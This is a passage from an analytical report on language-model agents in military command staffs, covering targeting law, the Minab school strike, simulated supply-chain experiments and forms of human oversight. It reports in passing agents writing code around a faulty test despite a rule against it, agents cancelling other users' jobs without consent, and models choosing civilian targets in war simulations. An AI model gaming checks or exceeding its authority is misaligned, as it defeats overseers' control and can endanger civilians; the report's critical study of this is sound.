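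Disciplined initiative means following orders until they no longer suit the situation, then acting within the commander's intent and reporting the change as soon as possible. Agents can fail by showing too little initiative, as when the force agent proposes a pointless strike, or by showing initiative without discipline, as when Vaid's agents wrote code around a faulty test despite a rule against it. Agents may also be slow to change how they organize their work. A study by He of 743,819 tool calls from systems in everyday use found that agents mostly decided in the opening rounds whether to delegate, and did not delegate more as their working memory filled up.

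Opinions differ on whether agents can understand intent. The National Defense University's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that current systems cannot interpret it accurately or judge the moral weight of consequences. Nichols disagrees, citing a hobby project in which dozens of agents on computers in a Maryland basement search for underpriced AI hardware and keep working towards that goal when their owner is unreachable. The project shows that agents can pursue a purpose without supervision, but the goal is simple and a mistake costs only money.

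Human staffs do not always meet the standard of mission command either. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The doctrine describes an ideal, so a fair test would compare agents with a real staff performing poorly.

### The staff loses contact

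Suppose the commander has approved a strike on the launchers in the yard for 18:00. At 16:30 enemy jamming cuts the commander off from the agents, which can still reach the air unit. At 17:00 a drone shows that the last civilians have left the road.

A centrally directed staff would let the strike go ahead because the order has not been cancelled. Agents given the commander's intent could infer that the strike no longer serves a purpose and tell the air unit to hold. The doctrine sets two tests for such a departure, which are whether it furthers the commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. Holding passes the first test but may fail the second, because the commander could have promised the road to a relief convoy at 19:00 without telling the agents.

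Suppose instead that the road is still full, and at 17:00 the drone shows the launchers driving to an orchard two kilometres away. The approved strike would hit an empty yard. Mission command would require a human lieutenant to find another way to protect the road, which might mean attacking the orchard. If agents did the same, they would be choosing a new target without a human decision, which the Pentagon says its Agent Network does not do. A staff cannot give agents the full freedom of mission command and also guarantee that a person approves every target.

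One option is to let agents cancel or delay an action but never start one. This can also do harm. If the fusion agent has misread the drone's pictures and the launchers are still in the yard, the agents will have called off the strike that would have protected the road.

The commander could also decide more in advance, for example by approving an attack on the launchers anywhere inside a marked area with no buildings, until 18:30. A person would then have set the purpose, place and time limit, but the agents would still have to judge whether the long vehicles in the orchard were the same launchers or the drilling company's trucks. A human deputy who can reach both the agents and the air unit would be a better safeguard than either rule.

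Doctrine on levels of control supports the same conclusion. Agents' short record, uneven skills and lack of accountability are reasons for tight control, as are the high risk and legal ambiguity of strikes. A search through old reports carries little risk, so a commander could leave the method to the agents and check the result.

### Smaller staffs or human staffs?

Some reformers want agents to take over much of the staff's work. In the CSIS report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that a staff system inherited from Napoleon is too slow for modern war, and that China plans to disrupt American command networks with cyberattacks and long-range strikes. They want smaller headquarters in which agents combine intelligence and recommend actions, cutting decision time from days to minutes. Jensen adds in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command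 structures* (2025) that headquarters have grown so large that coordination itself endangers mission command. On this view, agents could help restore delegation by removing layers of staff.

The CSIS team compared three designs and preferred one it calls the Adaptive Staff Model. According to American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), people and agents in this design revise the plan continuously and give the commander a set of options. The team tried it with several AI models and reports that it beat the alternatives each time. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. These ties are reasons to want an independent trial, though they don't make the conclusion wrong.

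Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) argue in *AI Command and Staff* that mission command "is not subject to automation". They divide command into an art, which includes judgement, leadership and a bond with the troops, and a science of control, which includes procedures and information systems. Machines can help with the science, in their view. But they argue that language models reason from past patterns, while war produces situations without precedent, and that handing staff work to agents separates violence from human moral responsibility. They repeated the distinction between art and science in a September podcast from War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal.

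Their argument from ability is weaker than their argument from responsibility. It draws on war games with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which they call anecdotal evidence, and newer models may already do some of what they considered impossible. The argument from responsibility does not depend on how capable the models are, since even an agent that made no mistakes could not answer to a court or to the families of the dead.

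The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Jensen and Strohmeyer keep people in charge of checking recommendations, and Wilcox and Metcalf accept software that supports a staff. They disagree about what a commander loses when the staff is cut. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers who "own" a problem because soldiers' lives depend on the answer. A smaller staff has fewer such officers, and those who remain get less practice at doing the work themselves.

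Speed could also lead senior commanders to make more of the decisions themselves. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that new technology may encourage senior leaders to bypass their staffs and overrule lower commanders, and might end mission command. A general who can question an agent about any platoon may be tempted to direct it.

Jensen and Strohmeyer's proposal depends on people taking over if the network fails. The Army could test that by switching off the agents halfway through an exercise and seeing whether the smaller staff can finish the plan.

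## What goes wrong when agents help to choose targets?

Before an attack, military staff must establish what the target is, how many civilians the attack would harm and whether a less harmful option exists. If agents divide this work but all consult the same record, a civilian building can pass every check because of one wrong entry. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 shows how much damage an outdated record can do, though no public evidence shows that a language model chose the school.

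### Three legal tests

The main rules on targets come from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but American military manuals apply the same basic principles, with some differences in detail.

The principle of distinction allows forces to attack only military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Soldiers often call power stations and ports "dual-use", but Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that the law has no such category. A power station is either a military objective or a civilian object. The test depends on a building's current use, so a barracks converted into a school is civilian even if it looks the same from above.

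Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No fixed formula exists for weighing the two, and the advantage depends on the purpose of the operation. In the invented staff's case, destroying the rocket launchers offers a large advantage while civilians are on the road and a much smaller one once they have left. A review agent that receives only the target entry can estimate the harm but lacks the information to weigh it against the advantage.

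American forces have also used a number called the non-combatant casualty value, which is how many civilian deaths they expect from a strike. In Iraq in 2003, the Secretary of Defense or the president had to approve any strike with a value of 30 or more. The threshold determines who must approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be unlawful.

The third test, precautions, requires planners to do everything feasible to avoid or minimize civilian harm, including when they choose weapons and methods. What is feasible depends on the time and sensors available. Planners can usually wait an hour for a new photograph when the target is a building, but they may not be able to when launchers are about to fire.

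Drinkall cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who notes that humanitarian law is addressed only to human beings. An agent therefore cannot break that law by suggesting a hospital as a target, but a commander can break it by approving the suggestion.

### How one record can defeat every check

Suppose an intelligence database lists a walled yard as an artillery depot. The entry was correct five years ago, but a well-drilling company has since moved in. The fusion agent sees long vehicles in a new photograph, looks up the yard and reports probable rocket launchers. The outdated entry affected how the agent interpreted the photograph, but checking the photograph's date wouldn't reveal the problem because the photograph is current.

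The target agent then drops the word "probably", as it did with the misdated photograph. This omission has a legal effect, because a probable launcher needs further checks before anyone can treat it as a military objective, while an object reported as a launcher passes the test of distinction by definition. The target agent has therefore already answered the legal question by the time it reaches the review agent.

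The review agent consults the same database to estimate civilian harm. The database lists the site as a military depot, so the agent assumes that nobody inside is a civilian and counts only the three people in a neighbouring house. If the yard really belongs to the drilling company, 40 workers may be inside as well. The estimate is accurate for a depot, but it can't show whether the site is still one.

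An agent could do better by estimating the harm under both readings. If there is a 90% chance that the yard is a depot, expected civilian deaths are 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 43, or 7, assuming the strike kills everyone counted in the estimates. But giving the commander only the 7 would also be misleading, because it describes neither situation. Giving both figures, 3 deaths if the record is right and 43 if it is wrong, would show why someone should check the record before a strike. The average also cannot replace the test of distinction, since a low expected toll does not make a civilian workshop a lawful target.

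The staff can also fail the third test by leaving out options. Suppose the force agent finds that a night strike would hit the yard after the workers had gone home, and that a smaller bomb would spare the house. If the coordinator ranks options by speed and keeps only three, the commander may never see the night strike. The commander might then choose the least harmful option listed and still miss a better one. Listing each rejected option with the reason for rejecting it would take little space and would show the commander when an option had been dropped for being slower.

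### Drinkall's simulated air war

Drinkall tested a different danger, that a model may choose a civilian target even when the target is correctly identified. He adapted an earlier escalation study to simulate an air war among six fictional countries. The war begins when Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. One language model played all six countries, each as a separate agent with its own profile. In each of 14 turns, every agent explained its reasoning and chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Another model summarized the results for the next turn.

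Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. For each model, ten were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, with five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The rest included patrols, peace talks, alliances and sanctions.

He used four metrics:

- Civilian Target Rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.
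- Dual-use Target Rate is the same average for dual-use targets.
- Mean Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value is the average casualty value of the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose.
- Max Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages those peaks.

To assign the casualty values, Drinkall searched an Uppsala University database of armed conflict for events from 2015 to 2024. For each type of target, he took the three deadliest events he could clearly identify and averaged the civilian deaths. The three attacks on schools killed 100, 82 and 77 people, so a school received a value of 86. A bridge received 5, a railway station 30, a hospital 210 and a residential area of a city 221. With only three events per type, one attack can dominate the average. The hospital events killed 471, 100 and 60 people, so their average is more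 than twice the middle figure. Drinkall assigned no value to strikes on military targets, even though they can also kill civilians.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
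| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models breached the principle of distinction in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 did so significantly more often than the other two, while the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance. The models' rates of dual-use strikes did not differ significantly. LLaMA-3.1 also scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on both casualty metrics. Region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, though two models chose more dual-use strikes in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

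Across all models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each type of target had a fixed casualty value, so the increase means that the agents moved towards deadlier types. The share of turns with at least one civilian strike also rose, from 2.5% to 25.3%.

Civilian strikes were a small share of all actions. Six agents taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions per simulation. Choosing at random from the menu would have produced 42 civilian strikes, compared with 3.47 for the worst model. The models evidently avoided most civilian targets, but not reliably. The strikes were also clustered within simulations. Gemini-2.5's average implies 27 civilian strikes in total, all in five simulations, and the LLaMA-3.1 simulations with any civilian strikes also averaged about five. One strike may have made the next more likely,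 because the agents read a summary of earlier events, but Drinkall did not test this.

The results are weak evidence of how often a real staff of agents would propose an unlawful target. Each agent played a whole country, and Oceana's profile described it as ready to escalate. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu, on which half the actions were strikes, may have encouraged violence. He had no human players for comparison. The models are also old now, and he did not test versions tuned for military use, such as Defense Llama, which Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3 for planning. He thinks it plausible that such tendencies would survive retraining. Newer models could do better or worse, and the differences among the three he tested suggest that a headquarters should test the model it intends to use.

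The simulation also left out uncertainty about facts. The menu identified each target as a hospital, a school or a refugee camp and usually described the harm to civilians. An agent that refused every such strike could still approve an attack on a school that a database wrongly lists as a barracks.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) put the toll at more than 150 civilians, most of them children, and said the school had been on lists of verified targets.

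The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites Amnesty International's finding that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. Satellite analysis by the *Washington Post*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared in 2015 or early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

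American targeting data did not reflect these changes. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), the military's preliminary findings were that officers at U.S. Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Orenstein's (2026) legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, also focuses on an old classification that officers passed on without checking it against current imagery.

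An analyst had noticed the error and recorded the changes in a digital tool in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. An optional procedure called target vetting might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

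In July, CNN reported that the database had carried warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence. The version on KEYT gives the reason as "expediency". If these accounts are right, people knew that some of the data was stale and went ahead, so the missing note was not the only failure.

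The legal findings are harsher than the military's account. Human Rights Watch said the United States had clearly not taken all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding of an "indiscriminate attack" and says the mission rejected the idea that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. A database error could still explain the strike, because forces can aim precisely at a building they have misidentified.

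### What is known about AI's part

Reports disagree about AI's role in the school strike in Iran. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error probably did. They also said that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human review of a target list that had existed for years. If the school was already on that list, it could have been targeted without a language model nominating it.

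A later account gives AI a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Officials familiar with the inquiry listed a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes. The public account does not specify whether "AI-enabled" refers to image recognition, the matching of weapons to targets, or a language model.

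*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says AI tools almost certainly had some part in tracking or modelling the Minab target or choosing a weapon for it. It still attributes the error to old data and poor human diligence, and says cuts to the offices responsible for limiting civilian harm probably made these problems worse.

The Pentagon has not disclosed several facts that would help settle the matter: whether Maven ranked the school as a priority, whether any software checked the school's classification, and whether a language model summarized the school's record for an officer. As of late September, the military had neither published its inquiry nor formally accepted responsibility, though the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

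The case is therefore weak evidence about language models, though it is more informative about the records that agents would use. An agent with access only to the official database would have found the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An agent that could also read the 2019 note would have had a reason to object. A more capable model would not have made up for the missing link between the two systems.

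### Could software protect civilians?

The Minab case also supports an argument for using more software. Evidence that the building was a school was public, and a program could have searched for such evidence at every site on the list, which a hurried staff could not do. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated comparisons with services such as Google Maps, and a person to review any mismatch. Semafor notes that comparing old and new satellite pictures could have revealed the walls and entrance.

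Central Command has since adopted part of this idea. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistent records and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the official database, and some defence officials still expect errors. The reported changes could plausibly reduce mistakes, but the article gives no count of mistakes before and after them.

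Suppose software runs such checks on a list of 3,000 targets, 30 of which are really civilian sites. It flags 27 of those and, by mistake, 5% of the correct entries, or about 149. Analysts would then have 176 flags to examine, about one in seven of which would be a real error. At half an hour each, that would take 88 hours, compared with 1,500 for the whole list. Three civilian sites would still get through. These rates are invented, but they show how even a fairly inaccurate filter could save lives if analysts examine every flag.

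Agents that share a data feed also share its errors, so the checks would need outside evidence, such as a school's website or a recent picture. But an enemy could falsify public sources, for example by labeling a barracks as a school on an online map. A flag should therefore lead to further investigation rather than automatically removing the target from the list.

Software that reduces the error rate can still increase the total harm if it lets forces strike more often. With 1,000 targets and an error rate of 1%, ten strikes hit the wrong place, but with 3,000 targets and an error rate of 0.5%, 15 do. A claim that AI protects civilians therefore needs figures for both the number of strikes and their accuracy.

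A more accurate warning would be as easy to bypass as the ones the database reportedly gave before Minab. The Pentagon could require a named officer to resolve each warning before a strike on a fixed site, unless the target poses an immediate threat. This would delay some lawful attacks, but there is usually time to take a new photograph of a building that has stood in the same place for years.

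## What goes wrong when agents run military supply?

A supply mistake often goes unnoticed on the day it happens, whereas a targeting mistake can kill people within hours. If an agent records 400 shells that an artillery battery doesn't have, the battery keeps firing until it runs out, perhaps a week later. By then many other orders and convoys depend on the false figure, so one place runs short, another has a surplus, and trucks go to the wrong town.

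Human staffs make these mistakes too. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that the Army had shipped $1.2 billion more materiel to the theatre than its units acknowledged receiving. Units ordered the same items repeatedly because they could not track the first order, and they stripped vehicles for parts.

Military supply organizations are already using or testing agents. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 agentic bots run autonomously at the agency. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre. But the experiments that show how supply agents fail come from simulated businesses.

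### Keeping the guns supplied

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the U.S. Army resupplies its artillery. Maven let 20 people in one Army corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Guns that receive targets faster also use up ammunition faster, so they need faster resupply.

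Resupply currently has four steps. Staff forecast how much ammunition the planned targets will need. They collect each unit's status report, which lists stocks, consumption and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. They check these figures against what the depots hold and write an order. Finally, they find trucks, crews and passable roads for the delivery, and clear the route with the commanders whose areas it crosses. Much of this happens by voice, email and spreadsheet, and the status reports have a reputation for being "incomplete and inaccurate".

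Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding supply management to Maven, which already holds the targets. Units would report their stocks digitally, and the software would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send, then plan deliveries in minutes, much as parcel companies do. Nobody has built the full system. Most of it would be ordinary scheduling software, with language models confined to narrow jobs, so language-model agents' failures would matter mainly if the Army let agents decide what to order.

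The study names several risks. Officers may stop cross-checking figures because they assume the software has done it. Leaders may cut so much staff and time that nobody can take over when the software fails. Data may be missing or poisoned, and operators usually get no warning that an AI output is likely to be wrong. Drafting orders automatically would prevent copying errors, but it would also mean that no clerk copies the numbers and might notice an odd one.

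Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider data a bigger obstacle than software, because individual units keep many of the figures in their own files. They also concede that parcel companies don't deliver in contested areas. Unlike a parcel company, which can scan every package, a battery under fire may not report for a day.

### How small changes grow

Even accurate reports can lead to bad orders. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) describe the bullwhip effect, in which orders to a supplier vary more than sales to the buyer, and the distortion grows further up the supply chain. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* gives the example of Procter & Gamble's nappies. Babies used them at a steady rate and shop sales varied only modestly, but distributors' orders varied more, and the company's orders to suppliers varied more still.

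Suppose some guns go from firing 1,000 shells a day to 1,100. When orders from the level below rise, each of four levels of supply raises its own order by one and a half times that increase, as a precaution.

| Level | Increase it sees | Increase it orders | Total daily order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 100 | 150 | 1,150 |
| Brigade | 150 | 225 | 1,225 |
| Theatre depot | 225 | 338 | 1,338 |
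| National depot | 338 | 506 | 1,506 |

Firing has risen by 10%, but orders to the factory have risen by 51%. If the factory can meet them, about 400 surplus shells enter the system every day. After ten days the four levels hold about 4,000 surplus shells, and trucks have carried many of them instead of fuel. When the levels respond by cutting their orders, the cuts also grow on their way to the factory, and the guns may run short if firing picks up again.

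Delivery delays make this worse. Suppose a battery is 100 shells short on Monday and orders 100, which will arrive on Wednesday. On Tuesday it is still short, and an agent that ignores the shells already on the way will order 100 more.

The Army's supply chain for repair parts has the structure the bullwhip effect needs. Wang (2007), in *From Factory to Foxhole*, notes that it has suppliers, wholesale centres, retail suppliers and customers, like a commercial chain. *The Dynamics of the Government Supply Process for High-Value Spare Parts* modelled the equations that the government used to recommend orders. The equations worked when demand was constant or rose steadily, but produced a substantial bullwhip when demand varied. Older computer programs can therefore cause the problem too, not just language models.

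### Agents in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer distribution game. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next level up. Shipments take about two weeks, the players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The team pays for the stock it holds and for orders it cannot yet fill.

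Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language-model agent in each of the four positions and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Costs were 33% lower than the students' for teams running GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for teams running Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. Teams running earlier models had roughly double the students' costs. The percentages don't quite match the paper's listed costs, so they are best read as approximate.

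Each model played the 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

| Model in all four positions | Average cost | Worst game | Variation between games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

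GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than the average student team's. An army fights a campaign only once, so it cannot rely on the model's average over 30 games.

Long and colleagues call this instability the agent bullwhip. The retailer's orders barely differed from one game to the next, but the differences grew at each level up the chain and over the weeks. To separate the agents' part from the customers', the researchers split the variance of an order *q* into two terms, where D is the path of customer demand:

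Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term measures how much the expected order changes with demand, and the second measures how much orders vary between games with the same demand. Orders still varied widely when the researchers held demand at four units every week. The first term was then zero, so the agents had caused all of the variation.

The researchers tried voting, asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the games varied about as much as before. They argue that the model had no sound ordering policy, so asking again mostly repeated the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog.

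Sharing information helped only when the researchers chose carefully what to share. When a central agent passed on the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped GPT-4o mini greatly, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stocks and goods in transit often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to respond differently to such data. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing inventory data reduced the swings in human players' orders but did not end them. The system CSET proposes, which shows everyone everything, may therefore suit human planners better than agents.

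A spending limit reduced costs for every model the researchers tested, by up to 41%, because it stopped panic orders. In one version, they set the limit at twice the total customer demand. That is easy in a game with a known ending, but nobody knows in advance how many shells a war will require. A limit that blocks panic orders can also block a justified order during an enemy offensive.

Training worked best, but only when all four agents shared one model that learned from every level. Training a separate model for each level, based on that level's own costs, gave worse results than no training. If each service or contractor tuned its own supply agent to its own budget, the Army might get a similar result.

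### Noting a shortage without ordering more

Agents can also order too little. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 recent models as buyers for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. Each model worked alone, so the study covers single supply agents, not networks of them. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed rule that ordered enough to cover known orders, delivery time and a day and a half of reserve. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for a program that followed experienced buyers' practices.

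The agents often identified the problem in their notes but did not act on it. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days but kept its orders low, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. When such episodes were replayed with the orders that the agents' own notes called for, the business did better.

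Agents had even more trouble with delayed consequences. Some simulated customers cut their orders weeks after receiving short deliveries. Agents linked the cuts to the short deliveries in writing in 69 of 323 such runs, and they also protected all customers within three days in only 12 of those 69. In one Claude Opus 5.5 run, the agents blamed outside demand on day 33 and did not fix the problem until day 71.

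Sales records also understated demand when shelves were empty, because they did not show customers who left with nothing. Military records could mislead an agent in the same way. An artillery battery that has run out of shells fires none, so its recorded consumption falls to zero just when its need is greatest. An agent that forecasts from consumption would send the shells to other units.

### When several units share the trucks

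In the beer game, all four agents had the same goal, but real units also compete for fuel and transport. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such competition in 77 civilian scenarios. It compared a single agent serving every user with a team that had one agent per user. The settings were a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings.

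The table gives results for the first three as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in the teams could message one another.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

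In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, but that doesn't help a user who needed the job. In the group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't received it before acting.

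Applying this to an army is an inference. Suppose a brigade has ten fuel trucks and three battalions want six each. The first agent to book takes six, the second takes the remaining four, and the third battalion, which is guarding a road full of civilians, gets none. Each agent has done its best for its own battalion. If an agent then cancels another battalion's trucks to help the one on the road, the brigade may do better overall, but the battalion that lost its trucks may keep planning with fuel that isn't coming.

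Different remedies worked in different settings. Computing teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had an extra agent that did no jobs of its own and was told to rank work by value. In the merge queue, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader as with one, once every agent knew the order of priority. For group orders, a leader made no difference, but it helped to block the purchase until the agent had read its messages. A brigade could try two of these remedies with little effort, by giving every agent the commander's priorities and refusing any booking while messages are unread.

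Military agents might need less help than the civilian ones, because their units have a common commander who can rank their needs. A single transport agent would avoid the competition but bring back the danger that one coordinator's mistake could misdirect everyone.

Agents can also congest the roads they share. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

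At a conference in September, General Randall Reed, the head of U.S. Transportation Command, described a plan to have AI randomize supply routes so that an enemy cannot predict them (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). But convoy agents that run on the same model and receive the same ambush warning might all choose the same detour. Choosing routes with an ordinary random-number generator, from a list that planners have checked, would be safer than asking each agent to be unpredictable.

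### A plan built on a wrong stock figure

Supply errors also reach the commander through plans based on them. Suppose the invented staff's force agent proposes three days of artillery fire to protect the road, using 1,000 shells a day. The supply agent finds 3,400 shells in the records and reports that the plan is sustainable. But the figure is two days old, and the guns have fired 600 shells a day since. That leaves 2,200, so the guns will run out early on the third day, possibly with civilians still on the road.

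The supply agent did its task correctly, and nothing on the commander's page would look wrong. The answer "sustainable" also doesn't show how close the decision was. The plan had a margin of 400 shells, which the guns fire in 16 hours, so a stock report more than 16 hours old could miss a shortage. The commander could see this if the supply agent gave the margin and the age of the report.

Missing data can have the same effect as wrong data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planning software that needs four missiles of a particular type on a target. It finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but its data doesn't show whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile. The mission looks ready unless someone calls the squadron to check. A model can also ignore limits that are in plain view, as happened with a plan at the Army War College.

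An enemy could cause such errors deliberately. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* warns of malware in supply databases and of false GPS signals that misdirect convoys. Reed fears that manipulated algorithms could lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". No check that relies on the same database would catch a falsified stock figure, but a soldier could expose it by counting shells at the few batteries the plan depends on most.

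## Does human approval catch the errors?

Human approval catches some errors, but only if the reviewer can see the mistake, has time to look for it and feels free to refuse. In most experiments, soldiers and cadets did not simply accept whatever a machine recommended. Those experiments did not test reviewers working at wartime pace from a finished page, without the evidence behind it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

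### Approval, veto and advance limits

People use "human oversight" for three arrangements. Under approval, often called a human in the loop, the system takes each action only after a person agrees to it. Under a veto, or a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Under advance limits, a person decides what the system may attack, where and until when, but does not see each action.

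| Arrangement | Example from the invented staff | If the commander does nothing | Error most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The commander signs the page on the walled yard | No strike | A mistake that the page does not show |
| Veto | The commander has ten minutes to recall the aircraft | The strike goes ahead | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
| Advance limits | The commander allows attacks on launchers in a marked area until 18:30 | Strikes go ahead inside the area | Drilling trucks in the area that agents mistake for launchers |

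The difference between requiring a commander's approval and allowing a veto matters most when the commander is overloaded or out of contact. If the commander doesn't respond, a strike that requires approval won't happen even if it is a good one, while a strike subject only to a veto will go ahead even if it is a bad one. Approval can also turn into a veto in practice. If a headquarters expects its commander to sign nearly every page and treats each delay as a failure, the commander needs a special reason to refuse but not to sign.

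### What a reviewer needs

The commander could study the finished page for an hour without noticing that the photograph is misdated, because the page gives Thursday's date and five agents agree on it. If the commander opened the photograph, he or she would see Monday's date in under a minute. Extra time therefore helps little without independent evidence, meaning evidence that reaches the reviewer without passing through the agents under review.

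The reviewer also needs to see the rejected options, such as the night strike on the yard that the coordinator might leave off its page, and needs the authority to refuse. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes how incentives can discourage refusal. Commanders who rely on their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow the AI can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. An army could partly correct this by asking officers to record their reasons for approving as well as for refusing.

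Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a longer list of conditions, which also says that the reviewer should be trained and the system should be tested and predictable. The Pentagon's current policy makes these conditions harder to meet. It requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*), which leaves little time for testing or training.

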